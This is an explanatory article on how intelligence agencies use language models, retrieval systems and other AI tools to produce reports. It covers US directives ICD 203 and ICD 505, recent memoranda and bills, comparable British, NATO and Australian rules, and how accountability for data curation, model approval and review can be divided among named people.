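# Human accountability for AI-assisted intelligence: curating the data and checking the output

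## How an intelligence report is made and where AI enters

Intelligence agencies and armed forces gather information about foreign governments, militaries and armed groups, and turn it into reports for policymakers and military commanders. Machine-learning systems now translate intercepted speech, find vehicles in satellite images and search archives. In the last few years, large language models (programs that produce text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT) have also begun to summarise source material and draft prose. Human accountability for AI-assisted intelligence is the set of duties and checks by which identifiable people still answer for the result. These people choose the data, check the draft, and can explain and retract a report if it is wrong.

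Accountability matters here because the reader of an intelligence report can rarely check it. In *AI and Expertise*, an article that the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published under a pen name, Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe what they can't and interpret what it finds. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, so a case officer recruits someone who can. An agency that gives part of this work to a model is delegating a second time, and the policymaker who reads the report usually can't tell which sentences the model wrote.

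### One report, from collection to release

In a hypothetical case, a defence minister wants to know whether a neighbouring state is about to move an air-defence missile brigade to a port near the border.

Collection comes first. A case officer meets an informant in the neighbour's army, a satellite photographs the brigade's garrison, and a listening station records its radio traffic. Each yields raw reporting, a record of what one source supplied, with little judgement about what it means. AI plays a fairly modest part at this stage, such as suggesting where to point a satellite next.

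Processing makes the raw material usable by transcribing and translating radio traffic, for example, or finding launchers in photographs. AI is best suited to this stage because there is far more material than linguists and image analysts can get through. An image detector draws boxes around objects that resemble launchers and gives each a score. A translation system turns an hour of speech into English text in moments. But if the system renders "we are getting ready" as "we are ready", everyone at later stages works from the English, and few will go back to the recording.

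The analyst then works out what it all means. She looks for everything the agency holds on the brigade, compares the informant's account with the images, asks whether the informant was in a position to know, and considers innocent explanations, such as a yearly spring exercise on the coast. She then judges that a move within two weeks is likely. AI enters as search, summary, and triage, which means sorting incoming material by apparent importance. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary of an April 2026 conference in Washington by its nonprofit host, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), reports that two recently retired CIA executives, Wayne McCool and Bruce Frost, presented automated triage and semantic search (search by meaning rather than exact words) as the way to reduce an overwhelming amount of data to a manageable one. Frost now works for Rhombus Power, a company that sells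 AI to government, so he has a stake in the claim. McCool said analysts should be free to experiment, as long as the unrefined output doesn't reach policymakers.

The analyst writes finished intelligence, a report that evaluates and interprets information for a decision-maker. It opens with a few key judgements and then sets out the evidence. A language model can produce the first draft from her notes, in which case the reasoning is already hers. It can also produce one directly from the raw reports, but then the model's output determines what gets mentioned and in what order, and she edits an argument that she did not make.

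Colleagues who know the subject then comment on the draft, and a reviewing editor, usually a senior analyst or a manager, decides whether it can go out. The editor asks whether the judgements follow from the evidence, whether "likely" is the right word, and what would change the analyst's mind. An editor with one afternoon will not reread forty raw reports, so review catches bad reasoning more readily than a misquoted source. Software can help by flagging unclear sentences and missing caveats.

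The agency then releases the report to people with the clearance and the need to read it. The minister reads a page, perhaps hears a briefing, asks how sure the analysts are and what they are relying on, and decides whether to move her own forces. She is accountable for that decision, and the agency for the report. AI can enter even after the agency's last check. If the minister's staff run the report through an AI summariser, nobody at the agency reviews the summary.

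### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, come from training. In training, a computer gives the model an enormous quantity of text (the training data), has it predict the next word or word fragment, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of answers makes the model follow instructions. To write, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats.

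No step in that loop looks up a fact. The probabilities are estimates of which words are likely to come next. "The brigade left on 4 May" and "the brigade left on 14 May" are equally fluent and may be almost equally probable, but at most one is true. Where the training data covered a subject heavily, the probable continuation is usually correct, which is why these models are useful. They are less reliable for intelligence, because the facts that matter tend to be recent, obscure or secret, and so absent from the training data. The model can still invent a well-formed sentence about them, which engineers call a hallucination. Nothing in the text marks it as invented, because the same process produces the grammar and confident tone whether the content is sound or not.

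The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which the system looks for relevant documents before the model writes anything. It runs as follows:

1. The analyst types a question: has the brigade received orders to move?
2. A search program compares the question with the retrieval collection, the body of documents that the agency has made available to the system. Typically it converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, built so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and ranks the passages by closeness to the question.
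3. The system copies the best few passages into the model's input, next to the question, with an instruction to answer from them and to cite them.
4. The model writes its answer, fragment by fragment as before, but now with the relevant text in its input.

This helps a good deal because the answer can draw on a report that arrived this morning, and the analyst can open the cited passage and read it. But the model still writes the answer by prediction, so it can misstate the passage it cites. Suppose the passage records that the informant had heard from a colleague that the brigade should prepare to move. If the answer reads "the brigade has orders to move" and cites that passage, the citation is real, but the answer omits that the information was hearsay and turns preparing to move into an order to move. Errors can also arise before the model is involved. The collection may lack the crucial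 document, or the search may rank it eleventh when the system copies only ten. If the passage itself is false, an answer that reports it accurately will be false too.

### Precision and recall

Engineers measure how well a search works by its precision, which is the share of returned items that are relevant, and its recall, which is the share of all relevant items that the search returned.

Say the agency holds 10,000 intercepted messages, and 20 of them concern the brigade's plans. A search returns 25 messages, of which 15 are relevant. Precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. An engineer can usually trade one for the other. If a looser setting returns 100 messages, including 19 of the 20 relevant ones, recall rises to 95%, but precision drops to 19% and the analyst has 81 irrelevant messages to read.

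The two figures should be kept apart because she experiences the two kinds of error differently. At the first setting, she sees the ten irrelevant messages and discards them, which takes a few minutes, but she does not see the five relevant ones that the search missed. If one of those five mentions the annual exercise, her judgement is wrong and nothing on the screen warns her. An image detector that draws no box around a camouflaged launcher also gives no warning of its error. Assuming that nothing is there because the machine found nothing is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking.

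### The standards a finished report has to meet

American intelligence agencies had written rules for sound analysis well before language models arrived, and those rules came out of a failure. In October 2002, the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint assessment, which judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, lists the estimate among those that stated their confidence without explaining it. By its account, the estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress to require, in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, that the agencies' products be evaluated for tradecraft, including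 how they express uncertainty.

The same law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, to make an individual or entity responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, politically independent, drawn from all available sources and properly argued, according to Harvard's Belfer Center (2024). Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 turned this requirement into working rules in 2007. ODNI revised the rules in January 2015 and, according to its public site intel.gov, again in June 2023.

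ICD 203 sets five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine tradecraft standards, which make up the fifth. In short form, a report should:

- describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods
- express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements
- keep the underlying information apart from the analyst's assumptions and judgements
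- consider alternative explanations
- be relevant to its reader and address implications
- argue clearly and logically
- explain how its judgements have changed, or why they haven't
- make accurate judgements
- use visual material where that helps.

The directive defines "likely" as a probability of roughly 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. It also forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the chance that the brigade will move with the quality of the evidence for that estimate.

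The standards apply whether a person or an AI drafted the report. ODNI's *ICD 505*, the directive on AI, leaves analytic bias to ICD 203. The standards can also affect a report long after its release. In February 2026, according to the CIA (2026), Director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 of the agency's products retracted or substantively revised because they fell short of the standards.

A language model can appear to satisfy much of ICD 203. It can insert "likely", add a paragraph on alternatives and label assumptions. But a reader can't tell from the wording whether the evidence supports "likely" or whether an informed person would take the alternative seriously.

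### How far adoption has gone by late 2026

Much of the public detail comes from one speech, which the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave on 9 April 2026 at the Washington conference mentioned above. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the fullest press account, reports him as saying that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. That figure is weaker evidence of daily use than it appears, because many projects may have been tests that do not lead to regular use. Politico's story, as reposted in Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), says that the agency *tested* 300 projects, with translation and the processing of large datasets as examples.

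Ellis said that within a couple of years, every CIA analytic platform will have "AI co-workers" built in, a classified version of generative AI. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said, but he expects it to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Drafting and thinking are harder to separate than this suggests, because the key judgements are where the thinking in a report is most concentrated. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

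Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently produced its first intelligence report by means of AI, and here the accounts part ways:

| Account | How it describes the report |
|---|---|
| Government Executive | AI "used to generate" a report for the first time |
| SCSP, the host | "AI-assisted" |
| Politico, via Simple News Channel | "autonomous" |
| Semafor | written "without human involvement" |

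None of these written accounts quotes the sentence in which Ellis described the report, so each adjective is a paraphrase. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* uses the phrase "fully autonomous", but it credits Politico and so is not an independent source. The strongest version is in Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), a short item that appeared eight days after the speech and includes no quotation to support the claim.

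It is also unclear what kind of report it was. An attendee's blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the branch that runs human sources. If that is right, the document may have been raw reporting, perhaps a write-up of what a source said. That would be a much smaller step than a machine-written assessment for the president. But the detail appears nowhere else, and the post is enthusiastic.

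Little is established beyond a senior official's public statement that the CIA had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. The report's subject, its readership and the amount of human editing remain unknown. "Autonomous" could well describe only the drafting, with an officer approving the text afterwards. In Politico's story, Ellis insists that humans will make the key decisions, which suggests that someone read the report before it went out but doesn't prove it.

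The pressure to move faster is easier to document. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns that without radical change the US agencies could become obsolete before they realise it. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that buying new enterprise technology used to take the CIA as long as 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment, and that the agency is now moving towards completing most acquisitions within six months. He promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and announced a drive to standardise the agency's data. He also said that good intelligence will always need good judgement and that only people can decide which path to follow. His commitments to speed and human judgement are presumably both sincere, but they conflict because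 reviewers need time to exercise judgement, and the case for the tools is largely that they save time.

The armed forces are under similar orders. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon that calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to find out how a new model errs on an agency's own material, and the error rates measured on its predecessor may no longer hold. The strategy also calls for contract terms that permit any lawful use of a model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Ellis said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it, and Government Executive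 reports that the agency wants to spread its work over several vendors. An analyst may therefore find that the model she uses changes more than once while she is following the same brigade.

At a cybersecurity conference in Washington on 8 September 2026, Ellis said the CIA was already giving its officers advanced AI models. MeriTalk reported that he also said the agency expected to find more uses for the models as it paired them with real-world data.

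## Deciding who answers for the data, the model and the report

When several people and a model have all worked on a report, it is hard to say afterwards whose mistake a false sentence was. Suppose the defence minister reads that the missile brigade "has orders to move" and sends her own forces to the border. The raw report behind that sentence contained only an informant's second-hand account of an instruction to prepare. One person chose the documents that the system could search, another set it to copy ten passages per question, the analyst accepted the sentence, an editor passed it, and a senior official released it. If the agency waits until this point to decide who should have caught the error, it will probably choose the analyst, because her name is on the draft, and it may then leave the search setting unchanged.

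The alternative is to assign the duties before anyone uses the system. It helps to keep two words apart here. A person is responsible for the work she does, and accountable for a decision if she must be able to explain it and accept the consequences. An official can hand the work to a colleague or a machine and stay accountable for the result. Six roles cover the ground:

| Role | Decides | Signs | Can be asked about |
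|---|---|---|---|
| Curator | What enters, stays in and leaves the training data or the retrieval collection | A dated statement of what the collection covers and lacks | Why a document was in the collection, or missing from it |
| Model owner | Which model and version run, on what settings and for which tasks | The approval for each use, with the test results behind it | Known error rates, and changes since the last test |
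| Analyst | What the evidence supports, and which machine outputs to accept | The draft and its judgements | The basis for each judgement, and which originals she read |
| Reviewer | Whether the sourcing and reasoning are good enough | A review record that lists what she did not check | Which statements she tested, and what she objected to |
| Releasing official | Whether the report goes out, when, to whom and with what warnings | The release | Whether the reviewers had enough time, and who holds the report now |
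| Chief AI officer | How the agency approves, audits and retires its systems | Registry entries and notices of waivers | Which systems are in use, what audits found, which rules the agency waived |

This is one workable division, and no public rule sets out all six roles. American rules give the chief AI officer a title and a list of duties, but cover most of the others in general phrases about staff and agencies. In a small unit, one person might be both curator and model owner. The analyst and the reviewer should be different people, since the purpose of a review is to have someone else check the work.

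The model owner has to be a government official even when a company runs the model. A vendor can supply test results, but it usually can't see how its model performs on the agency's own intercepts, and it has no say over what the agency uses the model for. Each row also needs the names of a person and a deputy, because offices are reorganised and renamed. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) planned to start a reorganisation in October 2026 that includes a new mission centre for AI, and that the CIA has renamed its Directorate of Digital Innovation and removed some of its functions. A form that lists that directorate as a model's owner now has the wrong name for the office.

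When the roles are filled, the inquiry into the brigade report can ask each person a different question. The curator can show that the informant's report was in the collection with its caveat. The model owner may have known from tests that the model tends to drop the words "he had heard that". If he did, the inquiry can ask why he approved it for drafting and whether he warned anyone. The analyst can say whether she opened the cited passage. More than one of them may have been at fault, and the agency learns more by hearing from all six people, even if each answer is partial, than by accepting one resignation.

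### What ICD 505 requires

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed ICD 505, the US directive on AI, on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The public copy, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes a technical amendment reflecting the new president's repeal of an order on diversity. The directive covers AI that the 18 agencies and offices of the intelligence community (IC) develop, buy or use.

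Under section D.6, the directive's central clause on accountability, IC personnel remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI. They therefore can't shift the blame to the AI, but the directive doesn't specify which of them must answer, or define "responsible" or "accountable". Section D.4 requires each agency to set up, through its chief AI officer, a process for identifying accountability when an output is unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased. A table like the one above is one way to comply, but a single paragraph making the user accountable in every case would presumably comply too.

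Section D.6 also requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI recommendations and findings "when appropriate". On a natural reading, a tool that returns only a threat score would fail this test, because nobody can challenge a score without seeing what produced it. The weak point is "when appropriate", because the clause gives no way to settle disagreements about what is appropriate. For example, an analyst may think it appropriate to reject a machine summary two hours before the minister's briefing, and her manager may not. Staff must also understand the appropriate use of each system they work with and are accountable for keeping to it, so the model owner has to write that use down.

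Section D.4 requires every system to be auditable for performance and compliance. The agency must audit each system periodically, and its staff must be able to review and verify the results. The directive sets no interval for these audits. The agency doing the audit is also the one that chose the system and wants to keep it, and outside inspection depends on other bodies. Section D.5 adds testing for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at whatever interval the agency thinks necessary.

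Section D.4 also requires agencies to document each of their models in a central registry. Staff across the IC can search it, although agencies may keep the most sensitive entries in separate registries. When an analyst receives a summary from another agency, a registry entry could be the only way to find out about the model that produced it. An entry's usefulness depends on what it contains, which the directive leaves to the IC's chief AI officer, an ODNI official who chairs a council of the agencies' own chief AI officers.

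The directive calls for an IC-wide set of minimum practices for managing risk, and an agency head may waive one of them without outside approval. The agency must report the waiver to the IC's chief AI officer within three days of issuing or renewing it, and that officer makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. Both officials are outside the agency and can ask about the waiver, but the directive gives them no explicit veto.

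D.5 also requires an agency to give the IC's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to its AI that could significantly harm another agency's operations. This conflicts with the Pentagon's current 30-day target for adopting new commercial models, which applies to several of the largest intelligence agencies because they are part of the Pentagon. If another agency depends on the system, the notice period alone takes up all 30 days, so the agency making the change has no time to test the model before giving notice.

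### Who falls outside the directive

ICD 505 exempts public AI systems that meet all four of these conditions: the system is generally available to the public without charge, staff use it on the same terms as everyone else, no IC agency has modified it, and the use complies with law and policy. The free version of a chatbot on the open internet qualifies, but a paid government account does not, and neither does a model that an agency has trained further on its own reports. Since nobody may paste classified material into a public website, the exemption mainly affects unclassified work, such as a first look at a foreign port's shipping notices.

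The exemption removes all of the directive except section D.5.b, which covers the risk framework, waivers and inventories. The audit, the registry entry and the clause that keeps staff accountable do not apply. An analyst who copies a false date from a free chatbot is still answerable under ICD 203, but no model owner is responsible for the tool, and nobody in government has to know how often it is wrong. An agency could fix this by having its model owner approve or bar particular public tools, as it would any other tool.

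A separate exclusion, for agencies within a larger department, applies to AI that the department supplies, that staff don't use for intelligence purposes and that doesn't run on IC networks. For example, the directive doesn't cover a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) employee's use of a Pentagon chatbot to tidy up a travel claim, but it does cover her use of the same chatbot to draft an assessment.

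It is less clear whether the directive covers an analyst at a combatant command, one of the joint headquarters that run US military operations. The directive applies to the IC as the National Security Act of 1947 defines it. That definition includes the DIA and the intelligence elements of the armed services but not the combatant commands, although the president, or the Director of National Intelligence jointly with a department's head, can designate further offices. Coverage seems to depend largely on who employs the analyst. Many civilian analysts at the commands are DIA employees, which puts them within an IC agency. A captain on the commander's own staff is probably outside the IC, unless a designation covers her office. If the tool belongs to an IC agency, the directive's rules on audits and registration apply whoever uses it. The accountability clause could therefore cover only one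 of two people working on the same draft with the same system.

The captain is still bound by rules because she answers to her chain of command. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI also make its personnel responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI, but they don't include a system of waivers and registries. That gap matters much less if a command draws up its own table of duties.

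### Whether the directive still stands

ICD 505 directs agencies to follow the restrictions on use and the minimum practices in two documents of October 2024: National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued, and a companion framework on AI governance and risk in national security.

President Trump replaced them on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but that phrase very probably covers it, since the framework was a companion document to NSM-25 and had the same date.

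The better reading is that ICD 505 still stands, with gaps wherever it refers to the 2024 documents. Someone could argue that it too is associated guidance, since according to its text it advances the goals of NSM-25, but it also rests on statutes and on Executive Order 12333, the long-standing order on intelligence activities. Under NSPM-11, agency heads must also update their policies once new government-wide guidance is out, which makes most sense if the existing policies stay in force until then.

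The most serious gap is in the rule on waivers. An agency reports a waiver when it departs from a minimum practice, but the directive takes those practices largely from documents that the president has withdrawn. The practices may survive if ODNI had already copied them into its own framework. Otherwise, an agency could argue that it has nothing left to waive and so nothing to report. The same doubt applies to the impact assessments the directive requires and to its one provision that covers free public AI.

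The memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. It is not publicly clear whether they met the deadline. Until the policy appears, an agency has to piece together its minimum obligations from the surviving parts of ICD 505 and the statutes.

Under NSPM-11, commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for ensuring that "these obligations" are met, but the obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, not the accuracy of intelligence reports. Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This clause helps the model owner more, because an owner who knows about a vendor's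 updates and can veto them can fairly answer for the version in use.

Opinion on the memorandum is sharply divided. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes NSM-25 as a burden on adoption and a source of dependence on single vendors. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), and called the references to constitutional rights lip service. The immediate difficulty for accountability is that agencies are under orders to speed up when the old rules are gone and new ones may not be in place.

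### The statute and the bills in Congress

A presidential memorandum can't repeal a statute, so 50 U.S.C. 3334m still binds ODNI. As reproduced on congress.wiki, the statute requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on acquiring and using AI and to review them every year. The policies must cover how agencies monitor a model's performance, when they retrain or retire it, how they audit it and what documents an auditor receives. Each agency head must name a senior official as chief AI officer. The first policies were due by 22 December 2024, and ICD 505, which cites the statute among its authorities, followed about four weeks later. A future director could rewrite all of ICD 505 but would still have to set a policy on audits.

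The statute also narrows the gap for public AI by requiring that its policies apply "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments. The policies therefore cover an agency that downloads a free model and runs it on a classified network, but they may not cover an employee who uses the same model on its public website.

The fiscal 2026 intelligence authorisation became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. Its section 6602 requires the head of each agency to track and evaluate the performance of AI, whether the agency bought it or built it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* lists what the two intelligence committees expect: records of where the data came from, continuing tests that include real-world conditions, stated conditions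 for retraining or decommissioning a system, and monitoring after the contract is signed. The statement guides how agencies carry out the Act, but its list is the committees' view of the minimum, not statutory text. In the table of duties, most of this work would fall to the model owner.

The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), went onto the Senate calendar on 20 May 2026. Several of its provisions would assign or trace responsibility:

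- Section 702 orders a review of every IC workflow in which AI informs lethal targeting. The report to Congress must state whether a human has to review AI outputs before anyone circulates them, and whether users learn a tool's limits, such as the cutoff date of its training data.
- Section 703 would make ODNI examine whether it can trace each action of an AI agent to a cleared person on whose behalf the agent acts.
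- Section 705 requires a report to the intelligence committees every 180 days on new uses of AI that agencies are considering, before those uses begin.
- Section 706 requires labels on AI outputs that feed lethal targeting, with a point of contact who can answer questions about the data and the system's performance.

The point of contact is a small measure, but it changes who has to answer. A targeting officer who doubts a machine-made map could call someone whose job is to know about it, whereas today she might be able to ask only the analyst who forwarded it. But section 706 covers only intelligence for lethal targeting, so the minister's report on the brigade would need such a label only if someone could reasonably judge it useful for a strike.

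Another provision, section 303, would abolish the post of IC chief data officer, whom ICD 505 makes responsible for setting minimum standards for documenting training data. Somebody would then have to reassign that duty. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (5 August 2026) lists the repeal among several others and doesn't mention this duty. The same report notes that section 603 would write ICD 203's analytic standards into law. That would make it much harder for a director to weaken the standards that a machine-written draft has to meet.

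The House committee passed its version in July 2026. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, the bill would create the post of IC chief AI officer by statute. Haines had designated someone to the role, but by that summer it was unclear whether anybody still held it. ICD 505 makes this officer accountable for the whole directive, including receiving every waiver and designating the model registry. If the post is empty, an agency can report a waiver within three days without anyone having to read it. Existing law has a milder version of the same flaw, since section 3334m assigns testing standards to this officer, or to another person the director picks, without creating the office.

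Neither bill was law by early October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* still describes the House version as approved in committee. The two chambers would have to agree on a single text, which may end up inside a much larger defence bill, as happened with the fiscal 2026 Act. Sections on labels or agents could easily change or be dropped.

### Rules in Britain, NATO and Australia

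The British Ministry of Defence comes closer than ICD 505 to naming who must answer for particular projects. Its November 2024 directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them requires clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems throughout their lives. Each major part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level, and the riskiest go to senior officials or ministers. That is an advantage over a waiver that an agency issues to itself. JSP 936 covers the ministry's own Defence Intelligence organisation, but not the Secret Intelligence Service or GCHQ, Britain's foreign intelligence and signals agencies, which are outside the ministry.

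NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use are more general. The one on responsibility and accountability requires clear human responsibility for AI applications, but the principles do not say who holds it. Most intelligence at NATO comes from member governments, which keep control of their sources and systems. An officer at NATO headquarters who receives a national assessment that an AI system helped to write may have no right to see the model's test results. The officer would have to ask the country that sent the assessment, where in practice the releasing official is the one who can answer.

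Australia has the clearest rule of the three on naming responsible officials. A government-wide policy that took effect in September 2024 gave agencies 90 days to designate officials accountable for their use of AI. The policy does not apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community, although they may adopt parts of it voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. People outside the United States can therefore often learn more about who answers for AI in a tax office than in an intelligence service. The intelligence services may well have strict internal rules, but outsiders can't check them.

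### Whether naming the analyst creates a scapegoat

All these rules keep a human answerable, and there is a serious objection to that. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can come to absorb the blame, even when they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

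One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor, their actions made things worse, and they received much of the early blame. Similarly, a citation at the end of a machine-written sentence shows only that the system attached a source, but a hurried reader takes it to mean that the source supports the sentence.

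The analyst can at least open the citation. The objection is stronger for errors she can't see on her screen, such as a relevant message that the search missed. She chose neither the model nor the search setting, so holding her accountable for "outcomes", as ICD 505 does, makes her answer partly for other people's decisions.

The usual reply is that a duty is fair only if the person also gets what it requires: time, access and the power to refuse. This principle seems right to me, but American rules only partly meet it.

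The power to refuse has the best support, because section D.6 of ICD 505 expressly provides for it. Access is only partly supported. Agency staff must be able to review audit results, and agencies must keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". But the original report may sit in a compartment that the analyst isn't cleared to read, so she can see the machine's summary but not the source. ICD 505 makes no provision for time.

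Suppose a machine-written draft contains 60 factual statements, and checking each one against its source takes five minutes. A full check would take five hours. An analyst with only two hours can check 24 statements, or 40% of the draft. If she signs for all 60, her signature is false, and she has been pushed into giving it. If she signs for the 24 and lists the other 36 as unchecked, the releasing official has to choose between waiting and sending the report with a warning, and he is accountable for that choice. The manager who set the deadline can then no longer shift its consequences onto the analyst.

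Another objection is that if six people are accountable for six things, perhaps nobody is accountable for the report. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and a table of duties could easily make it worse, since each person can show that they did their own part. The best protection is to keep the releasing official accountable for the whole report, including the decision to trust the other five. He doesn't need to have checked the search settings himself, but he should be able to say who did and what they found. If nobody checked them, he is more at fault than the analyst.

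Some errors will remain that no individual could reasonably have prevented. An informant may lie convincingly, or a model may fail in a way that no test had revealed. The agency still owes the minister an explanation and a correction for such errors, but it has no good reason to punish anyone. Staff who expect to be punished anyway will hide what they know about a system's faults, even from the model owner, who most needs to know.

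An agency can find out fairly easily whether its analysts can refuse in practice. It can count how often in the past year they rejected a machine output or held up a report to check one, and look at what happened to them afterwards. If the count is zero in an office that produces hundreds of machine-assisted drafts, the analysts probably have only a formal power to refuse.

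## Choosing and maintaining the data the system draws on

An analyst can reject a machine output only if she notices something wrong with it, and missing evidence is hard to notice. Other people have already decided what the system can draw on through three separate choices: what the model learned from, what further material to tune it on, and which documents it may search when she asks a question. Calling all of this "data" is unhelpful because different people make these choices and some are much easier to reverse than others.

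### What an agency can still change after it buys a model

The vendor usually chooses a large language model's training data, and that choice is final by the time an agency buys the model. The vendor may tell customers the data's cutoff date and the general kinds of source, but it rarely gives a full list. The agency can question the vendor, test the model for gaps or buy a different one, but it can't remove a single false newspaper article, because training has spread the article's influence across billions of parameters.

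Tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as past reports in the agency's house style. The agency or its contractor picks the examples, and the model owner should approve them. If the result is bad, the agency can go back to the vendor's version. But to be sure of removing one example's effect, it has to repeat the tuning without that example.

The retrieval collection is the easiest to change. The curator can add a report and delete it the same day without changing the model. The agency can also keep the collection when it changes vendors, whereas it has to redo its tuning on each new model.

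Classification is another reason to put sensitive material in the collection rather than tune the model on it. Under ICD 505, if a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the strictest markings found in that data. An agency that tunes a model on one closely held set of reports may therefore have to restrict everything the model writes, including a summary of a newspaper.

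Even with a good collection, the model can answer from its training data. It may name the brigade's former commander as the current one because that name appears in thousands of old articles. A simple test is to switch off the search and ask the question again. If the model gives the same answer, the retrieved documents may have contributed nothing.

### Documenting what went into the model

ICD 505 requires standards for documenting training data. These must cover at least imputed data (values estimated to fill gaps), augmented data (altered copies of real examples) and synthetic data (program-generated examples). This is a sensible minimum, since a detector trained on computer-generated images of launchers may do badly on real ones under camouflage nets.

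The best-known format for such a record is the datasheet, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its operating limits. Their version lists questions about why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it.

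For a launcher detector, the datasheet should state which satellites took the images, in which countries and seasons, and how many show launchers under cover. If all the images come from deserts in summer, the model owner knows to test the detector on snowy terrain before anyone relies on it there. A vendor can still keep some details secret, but a blank answer at least shows the buyer what information is missing.

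### The interim guidance on foundation models

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) contains the most detailed public American rules on these choices. Government lawyers wrote it for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. They were concerned with information about "US persons", roughly American citizens, permanent residents and US organisations. Each agency handles such information under Attorney General-approved guidelines that predate large language models.

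Under the guidance, an agency that buys a model has not generally "collected" the information the model was trained on, even though a model trained on much of the public web has learned from a great deal of information about Americans. Whether it has depends on the facts, particularly whether the agency can access the training data in its original form, and is authorised and intends to do so. An agency that arranges to inspect a vendor's training data therefore moves closer to collecting it, which gives its lawyers some reason to prefer that it not look. The guidance partly offsets this incentive by telling agencies to review the training data before they acquire a model, as far as is "reasonable and practicable".

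For a model that an agency has already bought, the guidance distinguishes modification, such as tuning, which changes the model's parameters, from augmentation, such as retrieval, which connects the model to more data or tools without changing its parameters. In both cases, if the agency uses information that its guidelines cover, the rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing that information still apply. For example, if the rules require a report to be deleted after a fixed period, the curator can easily delete it from the collection. But if the report was also a tuning example, the agency may have to tune the model again. Agencies must coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI before modifying or augmenting a model with material obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law on surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States.

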